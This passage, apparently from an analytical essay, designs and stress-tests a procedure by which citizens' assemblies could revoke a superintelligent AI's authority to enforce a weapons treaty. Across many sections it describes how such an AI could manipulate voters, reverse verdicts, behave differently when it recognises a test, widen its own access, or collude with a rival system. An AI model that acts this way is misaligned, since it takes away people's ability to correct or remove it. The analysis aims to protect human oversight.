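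Supporters of revocation and of retention could also each appoint an audit team, with tools that different developers built before the grant. Each team would have a reason to expose what the other overlooked. But both teams would have lived under the AI like everyone else, and so would any third team appointed to watch them. The chain of auditors has to end in checks that ordinary citizens can make, such as counting ballots or listening to a recording in their own language. No equally simple check exists for schooling, the media or ten years of private conversations.

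### Influence without a message

Some influence would not appear in the logs because it involves no messages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems take over that work, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if every AI system follows its instructions. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

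The weapons treaty shows how this could affect a revocation. If the AI verifies compliance more cheaply than human inspectors, governments stop training inspectors and universities close their courses. Fifteen years later, nobody else can enforce the treaty. A majority votes to keep the AI because removing it would be dangerous. They are right about the danger, and nobody has deceived them, but the same people might have voted for revocation while there were still inspectors to take over.

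This is closer to coercion, which Carroll and colleagues describe as leaving a person's judgement intact but reducing their acceptable choices to one. Here, that can happen without anyone intending it. It isn't manipulation, because the voters understand their situation.

An auditor would therefore have to measure dependence on AI as well as messages. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, which indicates whether people can still understand it. They concede that baselines for many such measures are hard to establish. Their argument is also a forecast based on incentives, and dependence can be a sign of success, as it is with electricity.

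For a vote on revocation, a regular drill would be more informative than any of these statistics. Human inspectors would do the AI's work for a month without its help, and the auditor would record what they could not do. Enforcement might suffer during that month, but the drills would keep enough inspectors in practice to take over if people voted for revocation.

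## Combining the safeguards into one decision rule

Drills for human inspectors are useful only if someone has the power to put the inspectors back in charge. The procedure below illustrates every step from the call for a test to the handover. Nobody has tried it, and the founders of a real grant of authority would have to choose their own numbers.

### The question

The wording of the question can decide the result. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each with different wording. The share of American adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55 to 77 per cent. Different dates and samples may explain part of the gap, but the precommitment should fix the exact question, in every language, before the AI receives its authority.

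For the AI that enforces the weapons treaty, the question could be "Should the power to order closures pass from the AI to the human inspectorate?" Naming the successor stops members from voting against the AI with different replacements in mind. Offering only yes or no prevents members who want a change from splitting their vote. On a ballot with three options, if 35 members voted to dissolve the AI's role, 25 to give it to another system and 40 to keep things as they are, "keep" would come first even though 60 wanted a change.

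Members answer the question with their own judgement. They aren't asked whether humanity has genuinely changed its mind, because nobody in the room could find that out. Evidence on that has to come from the second vote and the audit.

Assemblies are well suited to questions about values, such as how much risk of war people will accept to govern themselves, because experts have no better claim than anyone else to answer them. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialist knowledge and often has to happen quickly. They are also too slow to respond to an emergency, but they can decide in advance what officials may do in one and judge afterwards whether the officials kept within those limits.

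In the illustration, chemists and weapons inspectors therefore report on whether the closed laboratories were dangerous. If they disagree, the advocates debate the point and members vote on which finding to rely on. In an emergency, officials may suspend the AI for up to 30 days under conditions an assembly set earlier. The members decide everything else about the AI's authority.

Facts and values will still mix, since calling a laboratory "dangerous" implies a view about how much risk is too much. People also tend to answer the question they care about rather than the one they were asked. Rost describes an EU procedure in which national parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at a lower level of government. Twelve parliaments used it in 2012 against a proposal on the right to collective action, but according to two legal scholars, their objections largely concerned the proposal's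 political merits. Assembly members might likewise vote for revocation because they dislike one closure.

### What current proposals would let citizens decide

Existing proposals for citizens' assemblies on AI differ mostly in how much force the citizens' decisions would have. None appears to cover revoking binding authority that an AI already holds.

Taiwan has run an assembly on a narrower subject. Tang, the country's first digital minister, describes how organisers in 2024 texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent advertisements made with generative AI. They chose a group of 447 people that resembled the population and seated them at tables of ten. AI systems only facilitated the discussions, and for an idea to go forward, its proposer had to convince the other nine people at the table.

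In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called for a global assembly alongside local ones. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore now fears there may not be time to begin that way and proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through the AI companies' own chat services, some of which reach about a billion people a month. Participants would then talk online, and national assemblies would follow and send their results to a global one. No court could enforce the resulting document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained its influence over decades.

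Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue for a global assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, that could slow development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather catch the stag together but will settle for a hare if he doubts the others will stay. On this view, companies and countries need assurance more than coercion. They need to be able to verify what their rivals are doing, and they need a witness they all believe.

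In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a national council whose decisions would have a more direct effect. A lottery would choose 100 Americans for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would select three "constitutions", documents setting out the values an AI model should follow. The federal government would buy only models trained on one of the three, though companies could refuse and give up the contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would assess how the models perform but not choose between constitutions. This division separates facts from values much as the illustration does. But the center would probably also compile and vet the council's training material, so its mistakes would reach every member.

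According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and Tasioulas suggested that a worldwide citizens' assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for a global assembly and for public power over AI's rules, goals, profits and ownership. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticizes a weaker scheme, in which the AI company Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude, but the company alone could decide what to do with their answers. A revocation verdict would be worthless if the AI or its developer could likewise decide what to do with it.

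### From the call to the handover

| Step | Rule in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Call | A third of the treaty states' parliaments within eight weeks, or an adverse audit |
| First round | Three isolated assemblies of 100 people, two of which must favour revocation |
| Interim | A human inspector must countersign every closure order |
| Second round | Three new assemblies a year later, with the same question and the same rule |
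| Audit | Auditors report before each verdict takes effect |
| Handover | The treaty states transfer the power to the inspectorate within 30 days |

The one-third threshold and the eight weeks come from the EU procedure, under which the European Commission must review its proposal but may keep it unchanged. In this design, however, the call obliges the organisers to hold a test. Neither the AI nor any AI developer can make the call or block it.

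Making tests easy to call increases the chance that a temptation will eventually pass one. Even if a temptation had only a 1 per cent chance of passing each test, there would be about a 22 per cent chance of at least one passing in 25 years of annual tests. But a general limit on how often people can hold a test would invite abuse, because the AI's supporters could call one when they expected to win and so block the next. In the illustration, a parliament that joins an unsuccessful call can't join another for three years, but the other parliaments still can.

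Each assembly has its own briefing team and pair of human advocates. Members receive the experts' findings, a fixed-length written case from the AI, and written replies to that case. They vote privately before they discuss the advocates' debate and again at the end. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* instead proposes parallel juries that each take one part of AI oversight, such as safety or the economy, with a further jury to resolve conflicts. Specialising would let each jury learn more, but only one jury would hear each question, so a manipulator would need to sway only that jury.

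Requiring only two of three assemblies to favour revocation prevents one unlucky draw from blocking it. If 55 per cent of the public would favour revocation after deliberating, and each assembly is a simple random sample, both rounds would favour it about 83 per cent of the time.

After a first "revoke" verdict, the AI continues to monitor laboratories for another year but can close one only with an inspector's signature. This restriction is easy to reverse if the second round disagrees, and it gives the inspectors practice. It also makes it harder for the AI to influence the second vote by timing its orders.

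The effect of an adverse audit depends on which way the manipulation pushed:

| Auditors find manipulation | Verdict "revoke" | Verdict "retain" |
|---|---|---|
| Towards revocation | Repeat the round | Verdict stands |
| Towards retention | Verdict stands | Repeat the round |

If assemblies vote to revoke the AI's authority even though it tried to prevent this, discovering those attempts is no reason to doubt the verdict. When a verdict fails the audit, the organisers repeat the round with new members but never declare the opposite result. Otherwise, either side could win by planting evidence that its opponent had manipulated the assemblies. Planted evidence could still cause delay, which benefits the AI because it stays in power during the repeat. The countersignature rule therefore also applies during any repeat that follows manipulation in favour of retention.

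Each side appoints an audit team. If the teams disagree about whether an influence was manipulative, a separate jury chosen by lottery decides, because whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether people would reject it if they understood it.

The treaty states' officials must carry out the final verdict. They stop giving legal force to the AI's orders, cancel its access to treaty systems and put the inspectors in charge. Nine states could hold the necessary keys, with any five able to complete the transfer, so that no single state could block it. The AI should not manage its own removal, because it could exaggerate the difficulties or create them. Tang similarly demands that people be able to pause, override or leave any democratic system without breaking essential services.

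### Where the safeguards conflict

Isolation protects members from the AI but also cuts off their advocates from new evidence. Suppose the AI uncovers a secret weapons plant in the second week. Letting the news in would open a channel that the AI controls, since it could choose when to announce a discovery, but without the news members might vote on a false picture. In the illustration, the news is held until the second round, which gives human inspectors time to visit the plant first. If the news would have changed the first round's decision, the delay means a year of restricted enforcement.

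Including more people creates a similar conflict. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) presents AI tools as a way to expand deliberation beyond assemblies of tens or hundreds of people. Landemore's worldwide consultation would depend on such tools, and she acknowledges that AI models aren't neutral and tend to compress the world's moral diversity. These flaws may be acceptable in a first draft that people can amend, but not in a binding verdict on an AI that may have influenced the tools.

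Repeated votes conflict with limiting the AI's contact with voters. A second round tests whether the first judgement lasts, but gives the AI another year to influence the public. The AI could also study the first assemblies' reasons to learn which arguments failed. To prevent this, the organisers could publish the verdict but seal the transcripts until the second vote. People would then live for a year with a decision whose reasons they couldn't read, which is a serious fault in a public institution. Publishing a short statement of reasons would be a reasonable compromise, though it would give the AI some of the same information.

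Shared evidence makes each assembly better informed but makes its errors less independent. Suppose that each of three assemblies is right with probability 0.75 if it collects its own evidence. A majority of them is then right about 84 per cent of the time. Suppose that a shared archive raises each assembly's accuracy to 0.85 when the archive is sound, but misleads all three in one case in ten. Their majority is right with probability:

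0.9 × (3 × 0.85² × 0.15 + 0.85³) ≈ 0.85

The two arrangements are almost equally good, so on these numbers a shared archive is worth having only if it misleads everyone in fewer than about one case in ten. No one could estimate that rate with confidence for an archive that includes the AI's own measurements. The organisers could give all three assemblies the human inspectors' records but withhold the AI's measurements from one. If that assembly alone voted for revocation, the auditors would know to examine the AI's measurements first.

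### Why "revoke" can be better evidence than "retain"

The strength of a verdict as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the verdict if people have genuinely changed their minds, divided by its probability if they are giving in to temptation. A ratio of 1 means that the verdict is no evidence either way. If a single vote favours revocation with probability 0.9 in a genuine case and 0.2 in a case of temptation, the ratios are:

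"revoke": 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

"retain": 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

Now suppose that the AI turns 80 per cent of "revoke" verdicts into "retain", whatever people really think. Only a fifth of the "revoke" verdicts survive, so their probabilities fall to 0.18 and 0.04. The ratios become:

"revoke": 0.18 / 0.04 = 4.5

"retain": 0.82 / 0.96 ≈ 0.85

The AI has removed the same proportion of "revoke" verdicts from both kinds of case, so their ratio is unchanged. But the "retain" verdicts now include most of the genuine changes of mind. If the probability of a genuine change was 0.3 before the test, it changes as follows:

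| "Revoke" verdicts the AI reverses | Ratio for "revoke" | Ratio for "retain" | Chance of a genuine change after "retain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.125 | 5% |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0.61 | 21% |
| 80% | 4.5 | 0.85 | 27% |
| All | No such verdicts | 1 | 30% |

People who suspect the AI of manipulation can therefore still learn something from a "revoke" verdict, but almost nothing from "retain". In the illustration, "retain" means only that the case for revocation has not succeeded yet. It doesn't extend the AI's term or prevent other parliaments from calling another test. The asymmetry makes "revoke" verdicts believable but doesn't make them common, since 82 per cent of genuine changes would still fail a single vote.

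The ratio for "revoke" stays at 4.5 only if the AI reverses the same share of "revoke" verdicts in both kinds of case. Considered judgements may be harder to reverse than passing anger. If the AI reversed 60 per cent of "revoke" verdicts in genuine cases and 90 per cent in cases of temptation, the ratio would rise to 0.36 / 0.02 = 18. But the AI might concentrate on genuine changes, because it expects temptations to fade before the second vote. If it reversed 80 per cent of "revoke" verdicts in genuine cases and none in cases of temptation, the ratio would be 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9, and a "revoke" verdict would be slight evidence of temptation.

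A rival who manipulates people towards revocation produces the opposite asymmetry. If a competing developer turned half of all "retain" verdicts into "revoke", the ratio for "revoke" would fall to 0.95 / 0.6 ≈ 1.6, while the ratio for "retain" would stay at 0.125. If both sides were manipulating people, we would learn little from either verdict.

The AI might also want its authority revoked. A minimally aligned AI would not seek freedom for its own purposes, but it might conclude that people would grant it wider powers after a few bad months without it. An AI that is less aligned than people believe might want to escape its constitutional limits. In either case it would push towards "revoke", so the auditors have to ask what the AI would gain from each result before anyone relies on the asymmetry.

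### Authority that expires

Under an expiry rule, authority ends on a set date unless people actively renew it. Tang wants such "sunset clauses" for high-impact AI, and Rost's specification requires periodic reauthorisation. Making expiry the default matters when the procedure stalls or the decision takes more than one vote. It makes no difference if a single valid vote decides, because an AI that can turn "end it" into "keep it" will do so whether or not authority expires by default.

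Suppose authority either lasts until two votes in a row favour revocation, or ends unless two votes in a row favour renewal. As before, 300 of 1,000 cases are genuine changes of mind and 700 are temptations, each vote is independent, and the probabilities of a vote to end the authority are the same as above.

| Rule | "End" verdicts the AI reverses | False retentions (of 300) | False revocations (of 700) |
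|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts until two votes revoke it | None | 57 | 28 |
| Ends unless two votes renew it | None | 3 | 252 |
| Lasts until two votes revoke it | 80% | 290 | 1 |
| Ends unless two votes renew it | 80% | 202 | 55 |

Without manipulation, the expiry rule prevents 54 false retentions but adds 224 false revocations, so it is worth having only if a false retention is more than four times as bad as a false revocation. If the AI reverses 80 per cent of the verdicts against it, the rule prevents about 89 false retentions and adds 54 false revocations, so it is worth having even if a false revocation is one and a half times as bad as a false retention. The choice between the rules therefore depends largely on how much people suspect the AI of manipulating them.

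The expiry rule also puts useful authority at risk when nobody particularly wants to end it. Suppose that in quiet times a vote goes against the AI by chance only 5 per cent of the time. The probability of losing one of two renewal votes is then nearly 10 per cent, and over five renewals the probability of losing the authority at least once is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

For the weapons treaty, each such loss could mean months of weaker inspections. The damage would be smaller if authority passed to trained human inspectors and a later vote could restore it. Longer terms would mean fewer accidents, but people would wait longer for the default to protect them.

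An expiry date can also become a formality. Rost cites research showing that emergency powers in the twentieth century increasingly outlasted the emergencies that justified them. If no human inspectorate can take over, people will have to renew the AI's authority whatever they think of it.

The illustration combines the two rules. The AI's authority lasts ten years, and two rounds of assemblies can revoke it at any time before then. Renewal requires two favourable rounds in the last two years. If the organisers have no valid result by the final date, perhaps because of repeated adverse audits, the power passes to the inspectors, so the AI can't keep its authority by prolonging the dispute.

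### Thresholds and rehearsals

How much evidence a revocation needs depends on the harm each error would do. Revocation is the better choice when:

prior odds × likelihood ratio > harm of a false revocation / harm of a false retention

As the first example showed, with a prior probability of 0.3, one "revoke" verdict is not quite enough to justify revocation if a false revocation is twice as bad as a missed one. Two independent "revoke" verdicts raise the odds to 0.3 / 0.7 × 4.5² ≈ 8.7, which is enough even if a false revocation is eight times as bad. Votes with correlated errors would justify less confidence. The ratio of harms is a question of values, so an assembly could set it before the AI receives its authority.

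A second round is a better safeguard against haste than requiring a larger majority within each assembly, which would mainly help the AI. Under a simple majority, the AI would have to change 11 minds to reverse a vote of 60 to 40 for revocation, but if revocation required 60 votes out of 100, it could block the same result by changing one. Even without manipulation, an assembly drawn from a public that was 60 per cent in favour would reach 60 votes only about 54 per cent of the time.

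Organisers could estimate the error rates by rehearsing the procedure on questions with known answers. For example, they might ask an assembly whether a factory had made nerve agents, after inspectors had settled the matter and sealed their report. The AI would argue for the wrong answer in some rehearsals and the right one in others. Organisers would need about 35 rehearsals to estimate a success rate of about 90 per cent to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating an error rate of about 20 per cent with the same precision would take about 60. Running so many month-long assemblies would be extremely expensive, so most rehearsals would have to use smaller groups and shorter sessions, which might be easier or harder to manipulate than the real ones.

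Like the debate experiments, these rehearsals would test only judgements of fact, not of values.

The AI might also behave differently when it recognises a rehearsal. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that safety testers were testing it. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, the model wrote much less of it. If a superintelligence manipulates a rehearsal, the organisers learn that their safeguards have failed, but if it behaves well, they learn little about what it would do with its authority at stake. They could also ask human persuaders and other developers' AI systems to attack the procedure, since these would have less reason to hold back. If those attacks failed, the organisers would know that the safeguards stop weaker persuaders, but a superintelligence might still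 get past them.

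## Whether any procedure can be trusted against a far more persuasive agent

No rehearsal can show how the safeguards would perform against a superintelligence whose authority was at stake, so people would have to decide partly by argument whether to trust them. Critics could argue that people would be unable to tell a manufactured judgement from a free one, that the safeguards would all fail at once, or that a test would be useless whenever people needed it.

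### A manufactured judgement with every sign of freedom

The indistinguishability argument does not seem to have a standard published version, but it could run as follows:

1. The AI can cause people to believe that it should keep its authority.
2. It can also cause every sign that they reached this belief freely. They give good reasons, answer objections, hold the view for years and approve of how they came to it.
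3. A test can examine only such signs.
4. Therefore, no test can tell whether people reached the belief freely.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if the signs are equally likely whether the belief is free or manufactured, their likelihood ratio is 1, and examining people for longer does not change the probability that the belief is free. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that a human veto could go unused in two ways, only one of which respects people's informed control over the AI, and that compliant behaviour cannot prove which has occurred. An AI that cared only about people's welfare would have no preference between the two.

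The second premise is the weakest. Some signs of a free judgement, such as people's reasons, are in their minds, but others are in the history of how they formed the belief. To cause every sign, the AI would have to control sealed records from before the grant of authority, the copies of its messages on people's own devices, and the opinions of people in regions it had not yet reached. It might manage some of this by persuading the officials who keep the records, but being far more persuasive than any person would not by itself give it control of all the evidence.

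The second premise also requires perfection. Suppose that 60 per cent of free beliefs and 40 per cent of manufactured ones show all the signs. If a belief is equally likely to be either, finding all the signs raises the probability that it is free from 50 to 60 per cent, which is weak evidence but not worthless. If 90 per cent of manufactured beliefs showed all the signs, finding them would lower that probability to 40 per cent, because free beliefs would be less likely to look so tidy. A superintelligence that understood this could leave a few inconsistencies in the beliefs it manufactured.

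If the first two premises hold without limit, an AI could manufacture any belief, including people's confidence in the test or their doubts about it. The argument then resembles philosophical scepticism, such as the suggestion that all of life might be a dream. People reasonably ignore the dream possibility because they have no particular evidence for it, but an AI that expects its removal to cause a war has a motive to manipulate them. The argument therefore gives good reason not to rely on examining the deciders alone, but it doesn't show that all other evidence is worthless.

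### Checks that depend on the same ability

Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability turns separate checks into a single one. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still replace its governors and question them with help from their own economists. Each check can make up for a weakness in another. With a superintelligence, legislators might be unable to follow its explanations, tell which results it caused, or be sure it could not evade a sanction. According to Rost, the AI's rule is also legitimate only if people understand the AI, and they are at its mercy unless they can contest its decisions. All of this depends on people being able to judge the AI for themselves.

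A simple calculation shows why this matters. If each of the five safeguards fails with probability 0.3, and they fail independently, the probability that all five fail is:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002

Now suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that people cannot judge the AI at all, in which case every safeguard fails. The probability that all five fail rises to about 25 per cent, and a sixth safeguard of the same kind would hardly reduce it, as with extra assemblies.

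However, the safeguards don't depend on people's judgement of the AI to the same extent:

| Safeguard | What people have to judge | What works without that judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Whether the evidence in the briefing is sound | Closed doors and a ban on devices |
| Several random bodies | Whether they share a misleading source | A public lottery |
| Advocates | Which argument is better | Equal time and claims submitted in advance |
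| Repeated votes | Whether the AI influenced people between votes | Fixed dates and identical wording |
| Audits | Whether an influence was manipulative | Sealed logs and recounts |

The mechanical parts in the last column could keep working even if people couldn't follow the AI's reasoning. They make the procedure harder to interfere with, but they don't ensure that members believe the truth. Rost therefore exaggerates how much of the test would fail, but identifies the part whose failure would matter most.

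Rost calls the gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to sustain the checks, so it is nearly true by definition that the checks fail beyond that point. This does not show that a particular superintelligence would be past it. Rost considers a related complaint, that a framework built from democratic theory was bound to condemn an AI ruler, and answers that the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely meet its standard for accountability, while software that helps judges sentence criminals partly fails its standard for legitimacy. This is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but it does not settle when the gap becomes radical. People might be able to check whether a laboratory made nerve agents, yet be unable to assess a forecast of war.

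### Which failures people could repair

Rost divides the failures into those that better technology could solve, those that better institutions could solve, and those that require new political theory.

| Kind of failure | Where it occurs | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on current technology | Accountability, willingness to accept correction | Better methods of reading an AI's reasoning, proven means of control |
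| Structural, but open to better design | Expanding powers, dependence on a single AI | Courts that enforce the mandate, several AIs that check each other |
| Structural, and needs new theory | Legitimacy, people's ability to contest the AI's power | Unknown |

Whether legitimacy is a technical problem depends on why people cannot follow the AI's reasoning. The reasoning may be merely opaque, like a document in an unknown script that researchers may learn to read, or it may be incomprehensible, so that people could not understand it even in full translation. Rost expects it to be incomprehensible, because an AI limited to reasoning that people can follow would lose much of its advantage, but concedes that legitimacy would become a technical problem if the reasoning proved only opaque.

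Rost also suggests restricting the AI to tasks that people can judge by results. This would reduce, but not end, people's dependence on the AI's explanations. The restriction would suit part of the weapons treaty. If the AI reports that illegal weapons have disappeared, human inspectors can visit laboratories to find out whether states have stopped making them or the AI has stopped finding them. They can't check as easily whether the treaty has prevented a war. People may also choose poor measures of success, and Rost points out that the AI might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captures what they care about.

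### The alignment dilemma

A critic could accept that some safeguards might work and still argue that none of them is worth having:

1. The AI is either well aligned or badly aligned.
2. If it is well aligned, it will do what people want on reflection, so they do not need a test.
3. If it is badly aligned, it will manipulate the test or ignore the result, so the test achieves nothing.
4. Therefore, the test is never worth having.

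The first premise leaves out many plausible cases. An AI might obey any recognised decision but overestimate the danger of war and argue too hard for keeping its authority. Another might be willing to manipulate voters but able to communicate only through laboratory reports and closure orders. A third might out-argue every human advocate but be unable to deceive two audit teams for ten years. In each case, people could reach either verdict, and the verdict could affect what happens.

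How much this reply achieves depends on how likely such cases are. Suppose that a test brings a benefit of 100 in an intermediate case, costs 10 in every case, and does a further 20 of harm in a badly aligned case by making people too confident. If the probability of an intermediate case is 0.3 and that of a badly aligned AI is also 0.3, the expected value is:

0.3 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 14

With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, it falls to −10. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dilemma is persuasive only if intermediate cases are rare, and nobody knows how rare they would be.

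### Freedom under a kindly ruler

The second premise is also doubtful, because people may have reason to want a way out even from an AI that treats them well. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. He gave an example in the online magazine *Persuasion*. In the 1760s, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared that it still had the right to impose such taxes. The colonists objected that a "kindly boss" was still a boss. *The Veto Variable* quotes Pettit's distinction between people who avoid interference because "the powers that be quite like you" and people who are more or less invulnerable to it.

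On this view, a population that could not contest a well-aligned AI's power would be unfree even if the AI never made a bad decision. A precommitment need not make people unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's remark that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drinks cupboard. The friend who holds the key is not a master if the alcoholic set the terms and can get the key back after sober reflection. But if the friend could always talk the alcoholic out of asking for it, getting it back would depend on the friend's goodwill.

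A rival tradition rejects this account of freedom and holds that people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them, so a kind ruler does not make them less free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers a different critic, who would replace non-domination with non-subordination, which the critic links less closely to freedom. Pettit's disagreement with this critic probably matters little for a revocation, since people who could not contest a superintelligence would be subordinated as well as dominated.

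The AI's supporters have a better defence in the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following its orders helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand the orders, but Rost notes that they must be able to assess the authority's record for themselves. Even this more permissive theory therefore requires people to keep some ability to judge the AI independently.

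Pettit's view gives a reason to want a test but no evidence that one would work. If the AI could obtain any verdict it wanted, people would be as subject to its power as if they had no vote. Rost thinks institutional reform may not be able to fix this, because the power comes from the gap in ability itself. *The Veto Variable* raises a further problem, which it leaves unresolved. If an AI could have a claim to freedom, a human right to overrule it at any time and for any reason would also be domination.

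### Limited access and a capable defender

Persuasion requires access as well as skill, which is one reason for hope. An AI that can only read sensors and issue orders on a standard form has few ways to influence voters, however skilled it is. The founders can set these limits when they grant the AI its authority, before anyone has to detect manipulation.

The difficulty is keeping the AI's access narrow. Rost describes three ways its role could grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first one well. In a crisis, it might act beyond its mandate and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries of a task are also often vague, so an AI that verifies a weapons treaty might need to monitor trade, then universities, then private messages. Each extension could be lawful and sensible, yet together they would give the AI the contact with voters that the founders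 had denied it.

People could also rely on a second AI of similar ability to expose manipulation. Rost thinks that several superintelligent systems with different objectives could reduce both dependence on a single AI and domination by it. But if the two AIs disagreed, people would have to decide which to believe, and they might not be able to. The second AI would help most when it could point to something people can check for themselves, which is also what makes debate useful to a weaker judge.

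Using a second system to defend against the first also makes people dependent on the second. Requiring both systems to approve every order would protect people somewhat better, since neither could act alone, but it would not help if both made the same mistake or colluded.

### Training away the incentive

Instead of trying to block or detect manipulation, engineers could try to build an AI that has no reason to attempt it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a training method for what they call "delicate" parts of the world. These are things, such as political beliefs, for which it is hard to specify a goal and which are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The method targets the same causal path that an auditor of incentives would look for:

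AI's action → people's beliefs → AI's reward

One approach rewards the AI only for effects it achieves other than by changing people's beliefs. Designers estimate what people would have believed if the AI had taken some default action, then calculate the reward as if people held those beliefs.

Suppose the treaty AI receives a reward of 100 if it keeps its authority and 40 if human inspectors take over. It can publish either a plain report or a frightening warning before the vote. By default, the chance of a "retain" verdict is 50 per cent.

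| Message | Real chance of "retain" | Ordinary reward | Reward with the chance held at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 50% | 70 | 70 |
| Frightening warning | 80% | 88 | 70 |

Ordinary training favours the warning by 18 points. With the new method, the AI gains nothing from frightening people, although a warning would still work if the AI published one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a simple simulated agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent trained with the new method takes the long one. If the person falls into the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path too. An AI trained this way might similarly avoid interfering with a vote but adapt to its result.

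A second simulation, of a system that recommends articles, shows the method's main weakness. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Likewise, the treaty AI would still have to explain its orders, and the explanations that best persuade laboratories to comply might also frighten voters.

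The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence does little harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust because people already face influences from many directions. That reason would apply less to people who had lived for decades under one dominant AI. Designers would also need to know what people would have believed without the AI's influence, which is the same problem that makes a long-term audit so difficult. An AI with no incentive to influence beliefs would also have no incentive to correct a false rumour about itself, so a human institution would have to do that.

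Despite these problems, the proposal has an advantage over the other safeguards because engineers could examine the training before the AI had any authority, while an assembly would have to detect manipulation after years under the AI's rule. But small simulations are very different from a superintelligence, and nobody has shown that the method would work on one.

### Early rules and the last judge

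People could also write the rules for revocation while AI systems are still weak enough for them to understand. Such rules would not depend on what a superintelligence later persuaded anyone to want. But people who fix rules early know less about what they will need. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) guesses that if he wrote ten inalienable rights into an AI, he would get at least three wrong. Later generations would also have to interpret the rules, and the AI could influence how they did so. Early rules that set fixed dates or lotteries carry less risk than early rules about what counts as a good reason to revoke, because dates and lotteries need little interpretation.

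Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and then act on it. He considered adding a human check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI started and decide only whether to proceed or stop. The judge could not edit the outcome, because anyone who could would have enormous power over the future.

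Repeated vetoes can still amount to steering. Choosing among three proposed outcomes gives the judge log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence, and choosing among sixteen gives 4. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Repetition also favours a bad proposal. If a judge wrongly approves one 10 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad proposals gets through is:

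1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a stricter version, in which a volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that no other information gets out. It also warns that the predicted future could contain material that hacks the mind of anyone who looks at it. Restricting the judge to a one-bit answer prevents them from controlling the future but does not protect them from what the AI shows them.

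For a revocation, a last judge would be one isolated person who decides whether the AI keeps its authority. This would be quicker than assembling hundreds of people and leave fewer witnesses and staff for the AI to influence, but the AI would have to change only one mind. Yudkowsky's judge also acts before the AI is running, when stopping it leaves humanity no worse off, whereas stopping an AI that already enforces a weapons treaty could cause a war. The judge might reject something good because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800, many of whom would have been horrified by interracial marriage.

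*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* lists other ways such a veto could fail. It concerns a judge whose idealised views a computer would predict, but most of its objections also apply to a living person. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. Sensible people who feared a rival project might disable it after several vetoes, thinking it was faulty. The judge might also share the mistaken assumption the designers had built the AI on. The post compares the veto to a seatbelt, which is dangerous if the driver thinks it protects against everything. A last judge therefore seems better suited to making a final check before people grant the authority than to replacing the assemblies that might later revoke it.

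### When a verdict still carries information

A verdict can be useful even if the AI has manipulated some of the people who reached it. It carries information as long as its probability depends on whether people have genuinely changed their minds. With the earlier probabilities of a "revoke" verdict (0.9 and 0.2), if the AI turns a share m of those verdicts into "retain", whatever people think, the likelihood ratio for "retain" is:

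(0.1 + 0.9m) / (0.8 + 0.2m)

The verdict becomes completely uninformative only when m is 1, but it can be too weak to rely on well before then. If the prior probability of a genuine change is 0.3, and people want no more than a 10 per cent chance that such a change has occurred when the verdict is "retain", the AI must reverse no more than about one in eight "revoke" verdicts. If the AI pushed only towards "retain", a "revoke" verdict would remain informative under much heavier manipulation.

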